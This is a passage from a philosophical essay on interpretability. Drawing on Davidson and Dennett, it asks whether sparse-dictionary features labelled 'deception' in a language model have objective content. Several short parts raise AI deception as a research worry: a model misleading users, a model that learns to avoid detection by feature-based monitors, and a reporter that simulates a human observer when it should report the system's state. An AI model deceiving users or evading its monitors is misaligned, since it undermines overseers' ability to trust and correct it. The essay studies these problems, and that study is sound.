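Davidson's comparison with Fahrenheit and Celsius suggests that content can be objective once we have chosen a scheme. If a Celsius thermometer reads 20 and a Fahrenheit thermometer reads 68, they may both be right. Similarly, we could say without contradiction that the model represents the half-truth as deception relative to the first dictionary but not relative to the second.

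The comparison works for temperature because we can convert between the scales without losing anything:

F = 1.8 C + 32

We can also use the formula to tell which claims are about the temperature and which are about the scale. The claim that 20°C is twice as hot as 10°C is about the scale, because the same temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. But the step from 10°C to 20°C equals the step from 20°C to 30°C on both scales, so a claim that these steps are equal is about the temperature.

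If two dictionaries each rebuilt every activation vector exactly, we could translate between their descriptions without loss by rebuilding the vector with one and encoding it with the other. But real dictionaries leave out part of the vector, and two dictionaries may leave out different parts.

Suppose one dictionary has the features "the model misleads", "the user misleads", "the model is honest" and "the user is honest", and another has "misleading", "honest", "the model" and "the user". All four features of the second dictionary are active both when the user is misleading an honest model and when the model is misleading an honest user. If they are equally strong in both cases, the difference between the cases is in the part of the vector that the second dictionary fails to rebuild. We can translate from the first dictionary into the second but not back, because the translation loses who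 is misleading whom, which is what a safety researcher most wants to know.

The temperature comparison therefore fits our three analysts if each dictionary records exact positions on the curve. For many real dictionaries, a better comparison is two thermometers, one of which has no marks below zero. Both can give correct readings, but they aren't interchangeable. There is still a fact about whether a given feature of a given dictionary is active, so this part of Davidson's view still holds. But we can't assume that rival dictionaries record the same facts in different ways.

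### Patterns that several descriptions capture

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explains how several descriptions can be right without being translations of one another. He printed frames of 900 dots in which groups of ten black dots alternate with groups of ten white ones, then added random errors. We could describe a frame by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits, or by giving the pattern and listing the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description shorter than the full list, whether or not anybody has thought of it. Giving the pattern and its exceptions could take as little as about 730 bits if a quarter of the dots are wrong, but it saves nothing if half are wrong.

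Dennett then imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a more complicated pattern that is wrong only 5% of the time. Both get rich, and there may be no reason to say that only one of them is right. Similarly, "deception" might describe a feature briefly but with many exceptions, while "false claims about a car's history that the buyer can't easily check" describes it at greater length with few. Both descriptions could capture a real pattern in the feature's activity.

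Dennett argues that sending a short name for a frame, such as "F", doesn't compress it, because a system able to name every possible frame would need names 900 bits long. This is also a good answer to the proof that any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that performs it. The match may need an enormous lookup table, which should count as part of the description.

Dennett also shows why a higher-level description can be useful even when we know every part of a system. In John Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid turn on or off according to one simple rule. In principle, somebody could build a chess computer out of trillions of these cells. Anyone who recognised it as a chess player could often predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of repeatedly applying the rule to every cell.

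Real patterns are common, though, so finding one doesn't show that the model has a concept. The feature for "papers" in an untrained network also captures a real pattern, but the pattern is in the text. Dennett's tolerance of rival interpretations also helps less with single cases. If Jones expects the next dot to be black and Brown expects it to be white, one of them will be wrong. Someone deciding whether to block an advertisement now also has a single case to get right.

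### Labels as tools

Jones could say that he only wants a pattern to make him rich, and we can judge a label in the same way, only by what it helps us predict or discover. We should use the feature that starts at 4 for monitoring if it is best at finding advertisements that customers later complain about, and the one that starts at 8 for steering if it is better at moving the model away from outright lies. We don't have to ask which of them really represents deception.

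Much interpretability research already works this way. When Anthropic used features to pick out suspicious transcripts, the researchers then examined what the model had done, so a poor label would mostly have wasted their time. People in other fields also use descriptions they know to be inaccurate. Dennett's example is that engineers generally use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's because it is simpler.

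But engineers can rely on Newton's mechanics because they know from Einstein where it fails. If we don't know why a label works, we can't tell when it will stop working. In the example of the guarded diamond, a reporter that translates the system's state and one that simulates a human observer are equally useful until thieves fool the camera. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly distinguish trusting an oracle because it has been right before from believing a prediction because we understand the reasons for it. A good record is enough if future cases resemble past ones, but a model that has learned to avoid detection may produce cases that don't.

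### Whether content depends on an interpreter

The claim that several interpretations fit equally well is separate from the claim that the content depends on who is interpreting. Whether a joke amuses Anna depends on her, but the question may still have a definite answer. There may be no definite answer to where exactly a mountain ends, and this doesn't depend on any particular person. Similarly, the three ways of dividing the curve would fit the car model equally well even if nobody had ever trained a dictionary on it.

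*Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* argues that the interpreter in theories like Davidson's and Lewis's is part of the method, not part of what makes an interpretation correct. We should say that bees see ultraviolet light even though people can't. If a lion could speak, the correct interpretation of its words should reflect what matters to lions, not what matters to us. The paper also quotes J. R. G. Williams's complaint that making one person's beliefs depend on an interpreter's beliefs and projects would lead to "a morass of circularities", since the interpreter's beliefs would need an interpreter too.

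On this account, what remains is common to all interpreters. Anyone interested in whether it is raining is also interested in whether it is true that it is raining. So it makes sense for any interpreter to use contents that can be true or false, whatever else they care about. Lewis's interpreter of Karl plays an even smaller role, because Lewis used the interpreter to state the constraints, which we could state without one.

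Actual analysts still matter, because they choose the dictionary, the test passages and the vocabulary, and so determine which interpretations anybody considers. This can lead them to the wrong label, but the content of the model's states doesn't depend on who analyses them. A harder problem is that our categories often depend on our interests. Sea water contains more impurities than a cup of tea, but we call only the first "water". Deception may be a category of this kind, because people care about whom they can trust. The advice to follow the lion's interests doesn't help much with a model that may have no interests, or none that we recognise.

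### Could a model have concepts that we can't translate?

If interpretations can differ this much, a model might think in concepts that no human language can express. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson 1974) argued that we can't make sense of a completely untranslatable language. A conceptual scheme is usually said to organise reality or to fit experience. Organising a cupboard means arranging the things in it, so we can describe another way of organising the world only if we can pick out some of the same things. Saying that a scheme fits all possible evidence just means that it is true. A completely alien scheme would therefore have to be true but untranslatable. Davidson denied that we understand this idea, because we explain what makes a foreign sentence true by translating it into a language we know.

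Davidson allowed for partial failures of translation, which we can make sense of when most of the translation succeeds. But in those cases we can't clearly separate a difference in concepts from a difference in opinions. If a friend calls a passing ketch a "yawl", which is a similar kind of boat, he may have misjudged where its rear mast is, or he may use the word differently from us. This is consistent with the comparison to temperature scales, because we can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and Davidson argued against the idea of schemes between which no conversion is possible.

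Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the possibility more seriously in the longer version of their paper. They define alien concepts as ones that matter to a model's computation but that people could never understand, even with good explanations. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that models have few or no such concepts. They regard some version of it as necessary for interpretability research but offer no argument for it.

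Davidson's argument gives them only limited support, because it is about speakers, and we can find out that a feature matters without translating it. Suppose a direction turns up in every dictionary and removing it ruins the model's predictions, but no label anyone tries predicts when it is active. Davidson could say that we have no reason to call it a concept, since it may be a piece of machinery, like the variable that counts repetitions in a program. He might be right, but the direction would still affect what the model does in a way we don't understand.

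However, failing to find a short label is weak evidence of an alien concept. We can explain ultraviolet light to people who will never see it, and we might describe the direction at length by what activates it and what it changes. The more realistic worry may be that some correct descriptions would be too long for anyone to use.

### Which uses need a single right answer

Sorting transcripts for people to read requires only reliable prediction. Steering requires only reliable prediction and a check for side effects. A researcher looking for ideas needs even less, because a bad label can still lead to a good experiment.

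To apply a label from one model to another, we need evidence that the two models work in the same way. Sun and Toneva compared models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families on a task in which John gives Mary a drink and the model has to name Mary. The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, but the average score between them was only 0.13. On this task, an explanation of a small Pythia model might also apply to a larger one, but we shouldn't expect it to apply to GPT-2. To say that a model has no representation of deception, we would need to search with different kinds of dictionary and find none, since a single dictionary could have missed it.

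Some uses of a label require us to pick the right interpretation. If a safety report states that a model knowingly misled a user, the evidence has to rule out role-play and honest error, because these would lead us to expect different behaviour later. The same is true of a system meant to detect what another model knows. In these cases, the rival interpretations imply different behaviour in situations that we can't easily create or check, so a good record in ordinary situations isn't enough.

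Moral questions are different, because we may want an answer even when nothing about the model's behaviour depends on it. We might ask whether a model is to blame for a lie, or whether a "distress" feature represents the model's own distress or the user's. If two interpretations give the same predictions for everything the model would do but different answers to such a question, we can't choose between them by predicting its behaviour better. If Quine is right about such a case, there is nothing further to discover, and we would have to decide how to treat the model without an answer.
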